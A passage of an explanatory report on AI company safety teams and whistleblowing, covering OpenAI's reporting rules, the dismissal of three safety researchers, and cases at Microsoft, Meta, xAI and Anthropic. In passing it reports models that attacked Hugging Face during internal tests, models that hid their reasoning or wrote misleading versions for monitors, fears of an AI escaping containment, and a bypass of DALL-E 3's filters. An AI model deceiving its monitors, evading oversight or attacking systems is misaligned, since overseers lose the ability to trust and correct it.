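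The company would need to check, as Cohen and colleagues did for drugs approved in December, that the late approvals weren't simply for the most complicated products. Somebody outside the product teams would also need to decide what counts as a serious fault, because a team that had rushed a launch would have a reason to record few faults.

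## Are employees more likely to raise concerns when there is a safety team?

NASA's safety staff attended the meetings about the foam that hit the space shuttle Columbia's wing, but Rodney Rocha, an engineer, still never sent the email he had written about his concerns. Engineers may keep quiet even when safety staff are present, though they would probably speak up even less without them. At AI companies, there are reasons to expect either fewer or more complaints after a safety team closes.

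The silencing prediction is that employees raise fewer concerns when there is no safety team. A safety team gives a worried engineer someone to tell who understands the problem and may support her in front of her manager. Without one, she has to go to the manager whose launch she is questioning, and she may decide to say nothing.

One prediction is that complaints become more visible when a company disbands its safety team, because the safety staff leave and then have less to lose by talking to a journalist.

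Both predictions can come true at once. Silencing affects internal reports, which are concerns raised inside the company through a manager or a formal channel. Exit affects external disclosures, which go to a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public. Suppose ten employees of the imaginary recruiting company notice a serious fault in a year:

| What they do | With a safety team | After the team closes |
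|---|---|---|
| Tell someone inside the company | 6 | 2 |
| Leave and tell a journalist | 0 | 2 |
| Say nothing | 4 | 6 |

After the safety team closed, the number of employees who told anyone about a concern fell from six to four. Newspaper readers would think employees had become more outspoken, because two stories had appeared where there were none before. The real fall might be larger, because safety staff look for faults that nobody else would notice, so fewer than ten people might have had anything to report once the team was gone.

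### What employees have told researchers

Researchers have learned more about why AI employees keep quiet than about whether a safety team helps them speak.

In 2024 Gladstone AI, a small company working for the US State Department, published a report based on conversations with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. According to *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024), some employees had shared worries privately. One thought their lab was lax about safety because it didn't want to slow down. Another thought their lab could not contain an AI that tried to escape, although the lab expected to build a very powerful one soon.

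Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told Perrigo that many of these people expected to lose their influence over future decisions if they spoke publicly. This gives the exit prediction some support, because employees with influence have a reason to stay quiet in public, and closing their team removes part of that reason. A safety team can therefore reduce external disclosures without making employees any less worried.

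Gladstone didn't say which labs the employees worked at, so readers can't check whether the most worried ones came from labs with strong safety teams or weak ones. It was also arguing for government action, which gave it a reason to choose the most alarming remarks.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who want to report problems at AI companies, interviewed current and former employees and contractors of the leading developers. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, a large share didn't know about or didn't understand their company's internal reporting system. One said it felt uncomfortable even to ask. Another expected that a formal report would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." At least one former employee said managers automatically learned who had attended the training on how to report.

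These answers fit what ethics staff told Ali and colleagues about the personal risk of asking for a delay. But AIWI campaigns for better protection and attracts people who have thought about reporting, and it hasn't published how many interviewees gave each answer.

AIWI has since designed a larger anonymous survey with Coventry University, open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them and how their company evaluates reports. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and AIWI says it won't compare companies. These choices should encourage nervous people to answer, but they also make it unlikely that the results will show whether staff at a company with a large safety team speak up more.

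Evidence from other industries helps explain what the number of reports means. Researchers at George Washington University studied nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. According to AIWI's summary of their 2020 study, companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. A high number of reports may therefore mean that employees trust the system, rather than that there is more wrongdoing. However, the researchers did not measure whether companies had ethics staff to receive the reports.

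Most people also seem to raise concerns internally before going outside their organisation. Three-quarters of those who received awards from the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had already done so, according to the programme's 2021 report. Award winners are unusual because they had a strong case and persisted, but the figure suggests that external disclosures often follow a failed internal report.

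### Departures and anonymous complaints

Some events after teams closed seem to fit the exit prediction. The public learned of the ethics team's warning about Microsoft's image generator from reporting on the team's closure. Jan Leike criticised OpenAI within days of resigning. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quoted his view that the company should spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring and preparing for its next models. OpenAI's leaders replied that it was acceptable to delay a release for safety work.

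However, OpenAI closed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams only once their leaders were leaving, so the closures can't have driven those leaders out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and safety at OpenAI, left in April 2024, while Superalignment still existed.

Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that his worries about the company's culture began before November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and then rehired him. Three directors who focused on the safety of very powerful AI lost their seats in the dispute, which he said "sort of sealed the deal" for him. The loss of influence seems to have come first, followed by the departures and then the closures. If so, keeping a safety team might not stop its members from leaving when they think nobody is listening.

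Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of very powerful AI, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. This is evidence that staff who stayed were silenced, but it comes from one critic, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

Some OpenAI employees began raising security concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, which cites five people familiar with the matter. They told senior leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get hold of the company's technology fairly easily. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

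These employees raised their concerns without needing a safety team, and they reached the top of the company. But they didn't get a response that satisfied them. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and in August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security work. A safety team with some authority might have got that result sooner, but one that could only pass on the concerns would have added little.

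Complaints are also increasingly anonymous. By April 2026 AIWI had documented six cases of AI insiders speaking out under their own names and 16 of insiders doing so anonymously, and it found that anonymous reports through journalists had far outpaced named ones in the previous year. *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), part of a scorecard of AI developers by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found no publicly reported whistleblowing or retaliation at OpenAI between summer and November 2025. Retaliation is punishment for raising a concern, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of shares.

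A shift towards anonymity is consistent with employees still having concerns but feeling less safe raising them. It could also reflect Anthropic's rapid growth or the increase in reporters covering these companies.

### What it cost to leave OpenAI

Until May 2024, many people who left OpenAI signed exit papers that forbade them from ever criticising the company, under a non-disparagement agreement, or mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or broke the terms, risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned.

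Kokotajlo refused. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, the equity he was risking made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued it at between $1.7 million and $2 million. He said he wanted to be able to criticise the company later, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had signed when he joined.

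Vox published an investigation of the agreements on 17 May 2024. Altman apologised the next day, saying that OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the clause threatening to do so. Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved the clause. The company promised to drop non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former employees from most existing ones.

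Such terms seem to have been common at OpenAI since 2017, and AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed them. Only five have said publicly that the company released them from the terms. Many others may have received the same release letter without mentioning it, but some may still be unsure what they are allowed to say.

The agreements undermine what would otherwise be the best test of the exit prediction. OpenAI closed the Superalignment team in the same week that Vox published its story, so if former employees criticised the company more in the following months, the reason could be either the closure or their new freedom to speak. The small number of complaints before May 2024 is also weak evidence, because the people best placed to complain had signed away the right to do so.

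In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI risks. Seven gave their names, and only one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, was a current employee. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, so they apparently thought it was risky to sign by name even after OpenAI had dropped the exit terms.

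In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements illegally stopped employees from warning regulators. Neither the SEC nor OpenAI has announced an outcome. The same month, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, a group of US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI banned retaliation and provided reporting channels, as it required its suppliers to do.

Anthropic had used similar terms in its standard severance agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since the beginning of June and would not enforce the old ones.

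### How a report moves through OpenAI

OpenAI now has the most detailed public rules on reporting concerns of any leading developer. OpenAI (2026) says it opened an anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. It published the rules that October and revised them in January 2026.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) allows anyone who works for the company, including interns and contractors, to report misconduct or AI safety concerns, which are handled through different procedures. Misconduct is a breach of the law or company policy, such as fraud, harassment or a deliberate breach of the AI safety rules. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that a product could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include gaps in testing before a launch, weak protection against misuse, and failure to follow the *Preparedness Framework*.

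An engineer who discovers that a colleague has faked an expense claim can tell her manager, the compliance department, human resources, the lawyers or the Integrity Line. The company aims to acknowledge her report within two business days, assigns an investigator with no conflict of interest, and normally updates her within 30 days. If she reports retaliation instead, someone might contact her again about a month after the case closes to ask whether it has continued.

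Suppose the same engineer thinks that the biological-weapons tests on a new model were too short. OpenAI encourages her to say so in the ordinary launch discussions, because judging such a concern takes a lot of technical context. If that fails or makes her uncomfortable, she can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line. Compliance staff then consult experts and ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may conclude that the proper people have already made a business decision, or they may take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

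OpenAI says this process "is not considered a formal investigation in nature". The company promises to tell the engineer when it has finished but sets no deadline. Concerns about a launch are usually more urgent than concerns about a false expense claim. Even a 30-day deadline would have been too long for GPT-4o, whose tests for catastrophic risks took about a week.

Companies have good reasons to handle safety concerns less formally than accusations of deliberate rule-breaking. Competent people often disagree about safety, and investigating every disagreement would discourage the ordinary arguments that make up most safety work. But this gives a worried employee an incentive to accuse someone of deliberately breaking the rules, because the company will then assign an investigator and set a timetable.

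The procedure also depends on a safety team, because Compliance staff can't judge a pathogen test themselves and the experts they consult are presumably OpenAI's own safety researchers. If few of those researchers were left, Compliance might have to consult the people who had chosen to shorten the test.

OpenAI protects people who report in good faith, help with an investigation or refuse to take part in misconduct. Its definition of retaliation includes subtle forms such as isolation, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager who wanted to punish a critic would probably describe the punishment as one of these. Employees may also go to a regulator, Congress or another public authority without telling the company. The protection doesn't cover leaks to the media, except in limited circumstances under European Union law. OpenAI still forbids staff to reveal trade secrets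 unless the law protects the disclosure.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported critics' objection that OpenAI's legal team ran the older version of the channel and would also have to defend the company against any claim. Compliance now manages the Integrity Line. AIWI still finds it unclear how separate the process is from OpenAI's lawyers, human resources staff and executives, and doubts that employees could enforce the company's promise not to retaliate.

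### What other companies publish

Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded that the company listed three channels for safety concerns, promised confidentiality and planned to publish more. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, welcomed the plan because no regulator or scandal had forced it. In December, Anthropic released rules for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

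Anthropic's rules are narrower in scope than OpenAI's. AIWI (2025) pointed out that they don't cover every violation of the law or misconduct unrelated to the scaling policy. An Anthropic employee who thought that a chatbot encouraged lonely people to depend on it might find that no rule in the scaling policy applied. An OpenAI employee with the same worry could report it as an AI safety concern. But a rule tied to a specific document is easier to apply, because an employee can point to the sentence the company broke.

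One Anthropic employee has said publicly that he would first raise a concern in the relevant team's internal chat channel. If that didn't work, he would use an anonymous platform run by an outside company, which he could reach from a private device or after leaving Anthropic.

| Company | Full reporting policy public by June 2026 | Score out of 10 for stating that secrecy terms can't block safety reports |
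|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 7 |
| Anthropic | No, only the rules on breaches of its scaling policy | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | No | 7 |
| Meta | No | 0 |
| xAI | No | 0 |

The scores come from the Future of Life Institute's January 2026 ratings, as AIWI reported them. A zero means the company has disclosed no such assurance, so its staff may have better protection than outsiders can see. Mistral, a French developer, doesn't publish its policy either.

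When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked xAI why it kept its policy private, xAI answered that the policy applied only to its employees. OpenAI's rules also apply only to people who work for OpenAI, so this answer doesn't explain much. The Information reported that another company, which it didn't name, responded to AIWI's campaign for publication with a cease-and-desist letter.

A published policy isn't necessarily a good one. None of these companies publishes the figures that would test the silencing prediction, which are how many reports it receives, how many are anonymous, and how many reporters have since left. More than half of 70 companies in a Dutch study published statistics on their whistleblowing cases, usually in the annual report, so such figures aren't too sensitive to release. OpenAI's would be especially useful because its Integrity Line opened a month before Superalignment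 closed and has operated through every reorganisation since. A quarterly count of safety concerns could show whether they fell after each reorganisation.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had raised concerns at a high level inside the company and had colleagues who understood them.

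In the summer of 2026, Balesni and Korbak worried mainly that new designs would let AI models reason for longer while writing down less. Current reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers read these steps to find out when a model is planning something it shouldn't, and OpenAI's staff used them to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper that called for developers to preserve the ability to monitor models this way.

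A Wall Street Journal article, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes what followed. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal, which he said he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He said that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text with him.

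Korbak told colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mia Glaese, who runs research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the records, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's own chat system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of the model's thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Greenblatt of the leak. Greenblatt denies it. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed the three in separate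 meetings, all at 2 p.m.

#### The researchers' account

All three fired researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI and say they never received a written explanation. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR, but that nobody told him what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason for his firing was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor models.

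Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said it gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang had done wrong.

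#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October, in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described in their public letter. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said critical debates about safety took place there every day. They declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private. A spokeswoman later said the use of Signal was unapproved but wasn't the only reason for the firings.

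The company's rules partly support it. The policy that protects people who raise concerns also lists using unapproved communication channels and disclosing confidential information as misconduct. OpenAI also had reason to worry about leaks. On 13 October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

Rob Wiblin, who presents a podcast on AI and other global problems, argued in an episode that also criticised Anthropic that the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person. His inference is reasonable but not conclusive. A company with good evidence might withhold it on its lawyers' advice, and three people caught up in one investigation could have broken different rules. The Journal's reporting also suggests that frightened managers may have seen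 the disappearing messages and assumed the worst, without any real leak by the researchers or any plan to silence them. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni as saying that part of him wished it was just a bad investigation by tired, paranoid people.

#### The effect on colleagues

The dismissals could silence the researchers' colleagues whichever account is true, because they don't know the evidence either. Even an employee who believes OpenAI's denial can't tell which conversation, app or document led to the three dismissals, so the safest response is to talk less to everyone outside the company.

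Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or speak to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody has surveyed the staff. The three researchers repeated the warning in their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The following weeks fit both predictions. The researchers' worries about Astra's successors became much better known once they had left, as the exit prediction implies, while anyone still at the company had a new reason to keep quiet.

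Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in 2024. The official reason was that he had shared a document with outside researchers. He said the company told him he would have received only a warning if he hadn't also written a memo about its security. OpenAI still had all three of its original safety groups at the time.

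In both years, belonging to a safety team seems to have helped people raise concerns but not to have protected them afterwards. Balesni could reach the chief scientist and a director because monitoring models was his field, and an engineer in another department would have struggled to get the same hearing. But the head of safety, to whom a worried researcher would naturally turn for support, told Korbak he had lost the company's trust.

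Outside evaluators may be affected first. Wang feared that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". OpenAI's reporting rules cover regulators and other public bodies but have no section on evaluators such as METR, so an engineer who wants to help one must guess what is allowed. Korbak has asked companies to write clear rules for these conversations. OpenAI could do that without reopening his case, for example by listing the apps staff may use and the subjects they must clear with a manager first.

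## When does telling outsiders change a product or a release?

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed reached a much larger audience after they left, but reaching more people doesn't by itself change a model. Measuring how often going public gets a product fixed would require a list of every employee who took a concern outside their company and a record of what the company did next. The closest substitute is a collection of cases from the nonprofit AIWI.

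### What AIWI counts

AIWI found more than 70 cases of whistleblowing at AI and technology companies and has published 22 of them, six with named insiders and 16 with anonymous ones. Four of the six named cases began with an internal complaint: those of Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru at Google, Lukasz Krupski at Tesla and Shane Jones at Microsoft. AIWI lists only outside channels for Frances Haugen of Meta, and for Daniel Kokotajlo and the other signers of the "Right to Warn" letter.

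AIWI reports that all six cases had some impact on the company, but it counts extra scrutiny from the public or regulators as an impact. By AIWI's labels, only three of the six led to a change in a product. Google ended a product, Tesla recalled two million vehicles, and Microsoft altered its image generator.

Even three in six is not a success rate, because AIWI built the collection from news articles, company websites and government records. If a regulator files a letter away and no journalist hears of it, the case never enters the collection. Suppose 100 employees take a concern outside, 20 of the cases reach the news, and five of those 20 lead to a product change. A researcher who relies on the news will conclude that every disclosure drew scrutiny and a quarter changed a product, when the true share that changed a product is 5%.

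The same selection bias makes internal reporting look worse than it is, because in nearly every case that reaches the news, internal reporting failed or was skipped. AIWI, whose founder is a campaigner, also invited the whistleblowers to review their case studies but did not contact the companies. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the OpenAI dismissals exposed the danger of letting them do so.

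The anonymous cases show fewer results. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* tracks 30 selected cases between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety. AIWI uses "safety" loosely, since the 16 include slow progress on OpenAI's data centres and a dispute over who owned its startup fund. All but three are about OpenAI or xAI. AIWI notes what each story led to, usually more news coverage, letters from politicians or an official investigation. Only one entry, about Meta's chatbots, records a company changing the rules for a product.

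### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, was not on any of its red teams, according to a company statement in TechTarget's *Microsoft whistleblower, OpenAI, the NYT, and ethical AI*. He tested image generators on his own initiative. On 1 December 2023 he told his managers that he had found a way around some of the filters in DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's Copilot Designer. They sent him to Microsoft's security incident system, where staff closed the case the same day. In a reply quoted by GeekWire, the staff said they monitored threats to Microsoft's own network and accounts, and suggested he try OpenAI's website. He did so on 9 December and heard nothing.

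On 14 December Jones posted an open letter on LinkedIn that urged OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3. His manager told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the post deleted at once, and he deleted it. He says the lawyers never explained why. At the end of January he wrote to Washington state's attorney general and three members of Congress, and he later met Senate staff. In February he described the images in an internal post that received more than 70,000 views.

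On 6 March 2024, Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), he told the board that he had sent it more than 200 worrying images. For example, the prompt "car accident" alone had produced an image of a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car.

Two days after the press covered his letters, Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts he complained about, including "pro choice", and the tool refused to draw children playing assassins with assault rifles. These changes came 14 weeks after his first report and about three weeks after a post that thousands of Microsoft employees had seen. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reported that other problems remained, such as violent scenes of car crashes.

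Microsoft and OpenAI denied Jones's original complaint, saying they had investigated his technique and that it did not get past their filters. An analyst told TechTarget that nobody else was reporting such images, although CNBC reproduced some of them, according to AIWI's *Shane Jones*. Microsoft had also strengthened its safeguards in late January, after fake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread online, so Jones was not responsible for every improvement. But the prompts Microsoft blocked in March matched his examples so closely that his letters, or the news coverage of them, were very probably the reason.

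Jones got much less than he wanted. He had asked Microsoft to take Copilot Designer off the market until it was safer, or at least to add warnings and raise the app's age rating from "Everyone" to "Mature 17+". He kept his job, but Microsoft never withdrew the product. The FTC confirmed that it had received his letter (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*) and has announced nothing since.

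Davi Ottenheimer, an executive at another technology company, told TechTarget that Jones had to go outside the company because Microsoft had closed its ethics and society team a year earlier. That team might have been sympathetic, but it might not have got him a better result, because it had failed to get its own fixes made to an earlier image generator.

Jones's account suggests that Microsoft lacked a working route between its safety staff and its product team. The Office of Responsible AI took reports at an email address that forwarded them to five people, and Jones received no tracking number. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him the office did not pass on reports about the product. Microsoft disagreed, saying it had "robust internal reporting channels" and had arranged meetings for him with product leaders and responsible-AI staff. The company had about 400 people working on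 responsible AI at the time, so a staff shortage is not the obvious explanation. Microsoft's security response centre now logs hundreds of AI cases a year, so the route has probably improved since.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on a 200-page internal document that set out what Meta's chatbots could say. The rules allowed the chatbots to talk to children in "romantic" or "sensual" ways and to give false medical information with a disclaimer. Meta's legal staff, its engineers and its chief ethicist had approved them.

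Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it, then changed its chatbot policies for teenagers more broadly. The latest news report that AIWI cites on the case is dated 29 August, which suggests that Meta made these changes in about two weeks. Attorneys general from 44 states wrote to AI companies, and the Senate and the FTC opened inquiries.

AIWI identifies the source only as a Meta employee and gives no job title or record of an internal complaint. The source may have worked on a safety team or come across the file by chance. Anyone who objected internally would probably have been arguing with the people who had approved the rules. The case matters for judging safety staff because reviewers had examined the rules and approved the wrong thing. An outsider was useful because the insiders shared a blind spot, or had made a trade-off they would not have wanted to defend in public.

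The disclosure also worked quickly because it was a document containing Meta's own rules, which the company could hardly dispute. Microsoft, by contrast, could dispute whether Jones's technique worked. Meta also risked little by changing the rules, since few customers would miss the feature. It would take testing to establish whether the chatbots then obeyed the new rules.

### OpenAI's adult mode

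In October 2025 Sam Altman announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which would write erotica for age-verified users. OpenAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* reports that Ryan Beiermeister, the company's vice-president of product policy, opposed it internally. Her job was presumably to help write the rules for what products may do, so she counts only loosely as responsible-AI staff.

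OpenAI dismissed her in January, within weeks of her objections, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. The Wall Street Journal reported the dispute, and the Financial Times later reported that other employees also objected to the product.

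In late March OpenAI put adult mode on hold indefinitely. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that the company wanted to study the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding. OpenAI also said it was focusing on other products, and it had scrapped its video app, Sora, in the previous week.

This is the only one of the three disclosures after which a company held back an unreleased product. That decision is also the hardest to credit to the people who spoke up, because OpenAI had several other reasons to stop. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, the company's own well-being advisers had unanimously opposed the plan, and investors thought the reward too small for the risk. The age-checking system had also mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT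 had 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would have let in 12 million of them if all had tried. The Grok image scandal had also shown the damage such a launch could do.

Press coverage of the objections may have been the deciding factor, but so may any of these others. OpenAI's other well-known cancellation, of GPT-6.1 Astra, followed the company's own tests. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported it to the public only after the decision.

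### Disclosures that came too early or too late

Some warnings reach the press before a release but change nothing. In September 2025, more than 30 current and former xAI data labellers told Business Insider that users had asked Grok for sexual material involving children and that Grok had sometimes produced it. AIWI adds that in 2024 xAI sent no reports to the American centre that collects evidence of such abuse, while other companies sent about 67,000 related to AI. Three months after the workers' warning, xAI put its image-editing tools into X, and the scandal over edited images of undressed women and children followed.

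The warning was well supported, since it was specific, came from dozens of people and preceded the launch. A later exposé in the Washington Post probably didn't cause the French police raid that AIWI lists among its consequences, because police can't normally plan a raid in a few days and governments were already investigating Grok by then. xAI restricted the tool after the images had spread.

At OpenAI, a disclosure came too late to prevent an attack. In June 2025 the company's software flagged a user who had described gun violence to ChatGPT. About a dozen employees read the messages, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. Leaders decided that the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold for contacting police, a credible and imminent risk, and banned the account. In February 2026, police say, the same person killed two relatives at home and then six people at a nearby school in Tumbler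 Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported the employees' debate after the attack, and Financial Express' *The chatbot killer* summarises that report.

In lawsuits described by Bond (2026) in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, victims' lawyers have since made the more serious claim that the company's global affairs team, which handles politics and public relations, overruled a recommendation to call the police. OpenAI denies this. If a court examines the messages, the public may learn whether that team overruled safety staff. An employee who had called the police alone in June would have revealed a user's private messages based on a judgement that some colleagues disputed, so staying silent was not unreasonable at the time.

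| Disclosure | Insider's job | Raised inside first | What the company changed | Time after publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's image generator, 2024 | Engineer outside the safety teams | Yes, for three months | Blocked some prompts | Two days |
| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Rewrote the rules | About two weeks |
| Requests to Grok, 2025 | Workers who labelled data | xAI's safety staff did, according to AIWI | Nothing visible before the December launch | |
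| OpenAI's adult mode, 2026 | Vice-president of product policy, and others | Yes | Put the launch on hold | Within about two months |

Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but the companies that made changes quickly gave up little. Microsoft lost almost nothing by blocking "pro choice" in an image tool, and Meta could delete a paragraph. Jones had asked for a withdrawal, but neither company withdrew its product. xAI would have had to give up a feature that its owner wanted and that later brought it many new users.

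### Letters and group warnings

Employees who speak as a group are harder to dismiss as individuals with a grievance, but they usually make broader demands, so the results are harder to see. The 13 people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024 argued that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They said ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because those laws cover illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

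The letter's signatories weren't asking for any product to change, so it would be unfair to judge the letter by whether one did. AIWI credits the campaign with influencing SB 53, a California law on AI safety. OpenAI gave way much faster on a narrower issue, its exit terms, and Altman apologised for them the day after Vox published them. In that case, as at Meta, journalists had documents to show.

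In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported a wider warning from more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. The sources also described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

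OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security. Both companies had announced these steps before the article came out, so the article can't have caused them.

The number of sources makes it unlikely that Mills was describing one person's worry. That number doesn't show how common the worry is, because Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees, and "familiar with the debates" could include outsiders. She did not break the sources down by company or job, so readers can't tell whether the fear is strongest among safety staff. The sources were also discussing something that a pre-release review doesn't fully cover, because a company that keeps a dangerous model for its own use has no launch to delay.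 The models that attacked Hugging Face did so during internal tests.

Politicians sometimes take up such warnings. By the end of October, 20 House Democrats had written to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause in place until independent oversight exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. The letter came about three weeks after the three dismissals. It can embarrass OpenAI, but its signers all belong to one party and can't by themselves order the company to do anything.

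### Public resignations

People who resign in public can speak more freely than those who stay, but they lose access to the product they are criticising. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in early September 2026. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI researching pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, and was not on a safety team. He wrote that AI developers sincerely believed their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

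Coxon's resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), which credited the letter with bringing three senators with very different views on AI behind the same bill. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Senior employees rarely agree in public with a colleague who has just resigned in protest.

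A month later Coxon told New York City Council that he wanted "some kind of slowdown on the frontier", according to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026). Dario Amodei had promised within days of the resignation that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators. The letter may have hurried him. But the Hugging Face attack and the reports on it had already put every developer under pressure, and a long essay with a proposal for the whole industry was probably being prepared before Coxon left.

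Other resignations give a company less to act on. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left in February 2026 with a letter that said "the world is in peril" from several connected crises. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns* reported that he hoped to study poetry. He wrote that he had seen how hard it was, at the company and in himself, to let values govern actions, but he named no product or decision. Coxon was a less obvious authority on safety than Sharma, but his claim was more specific and spread more widely.

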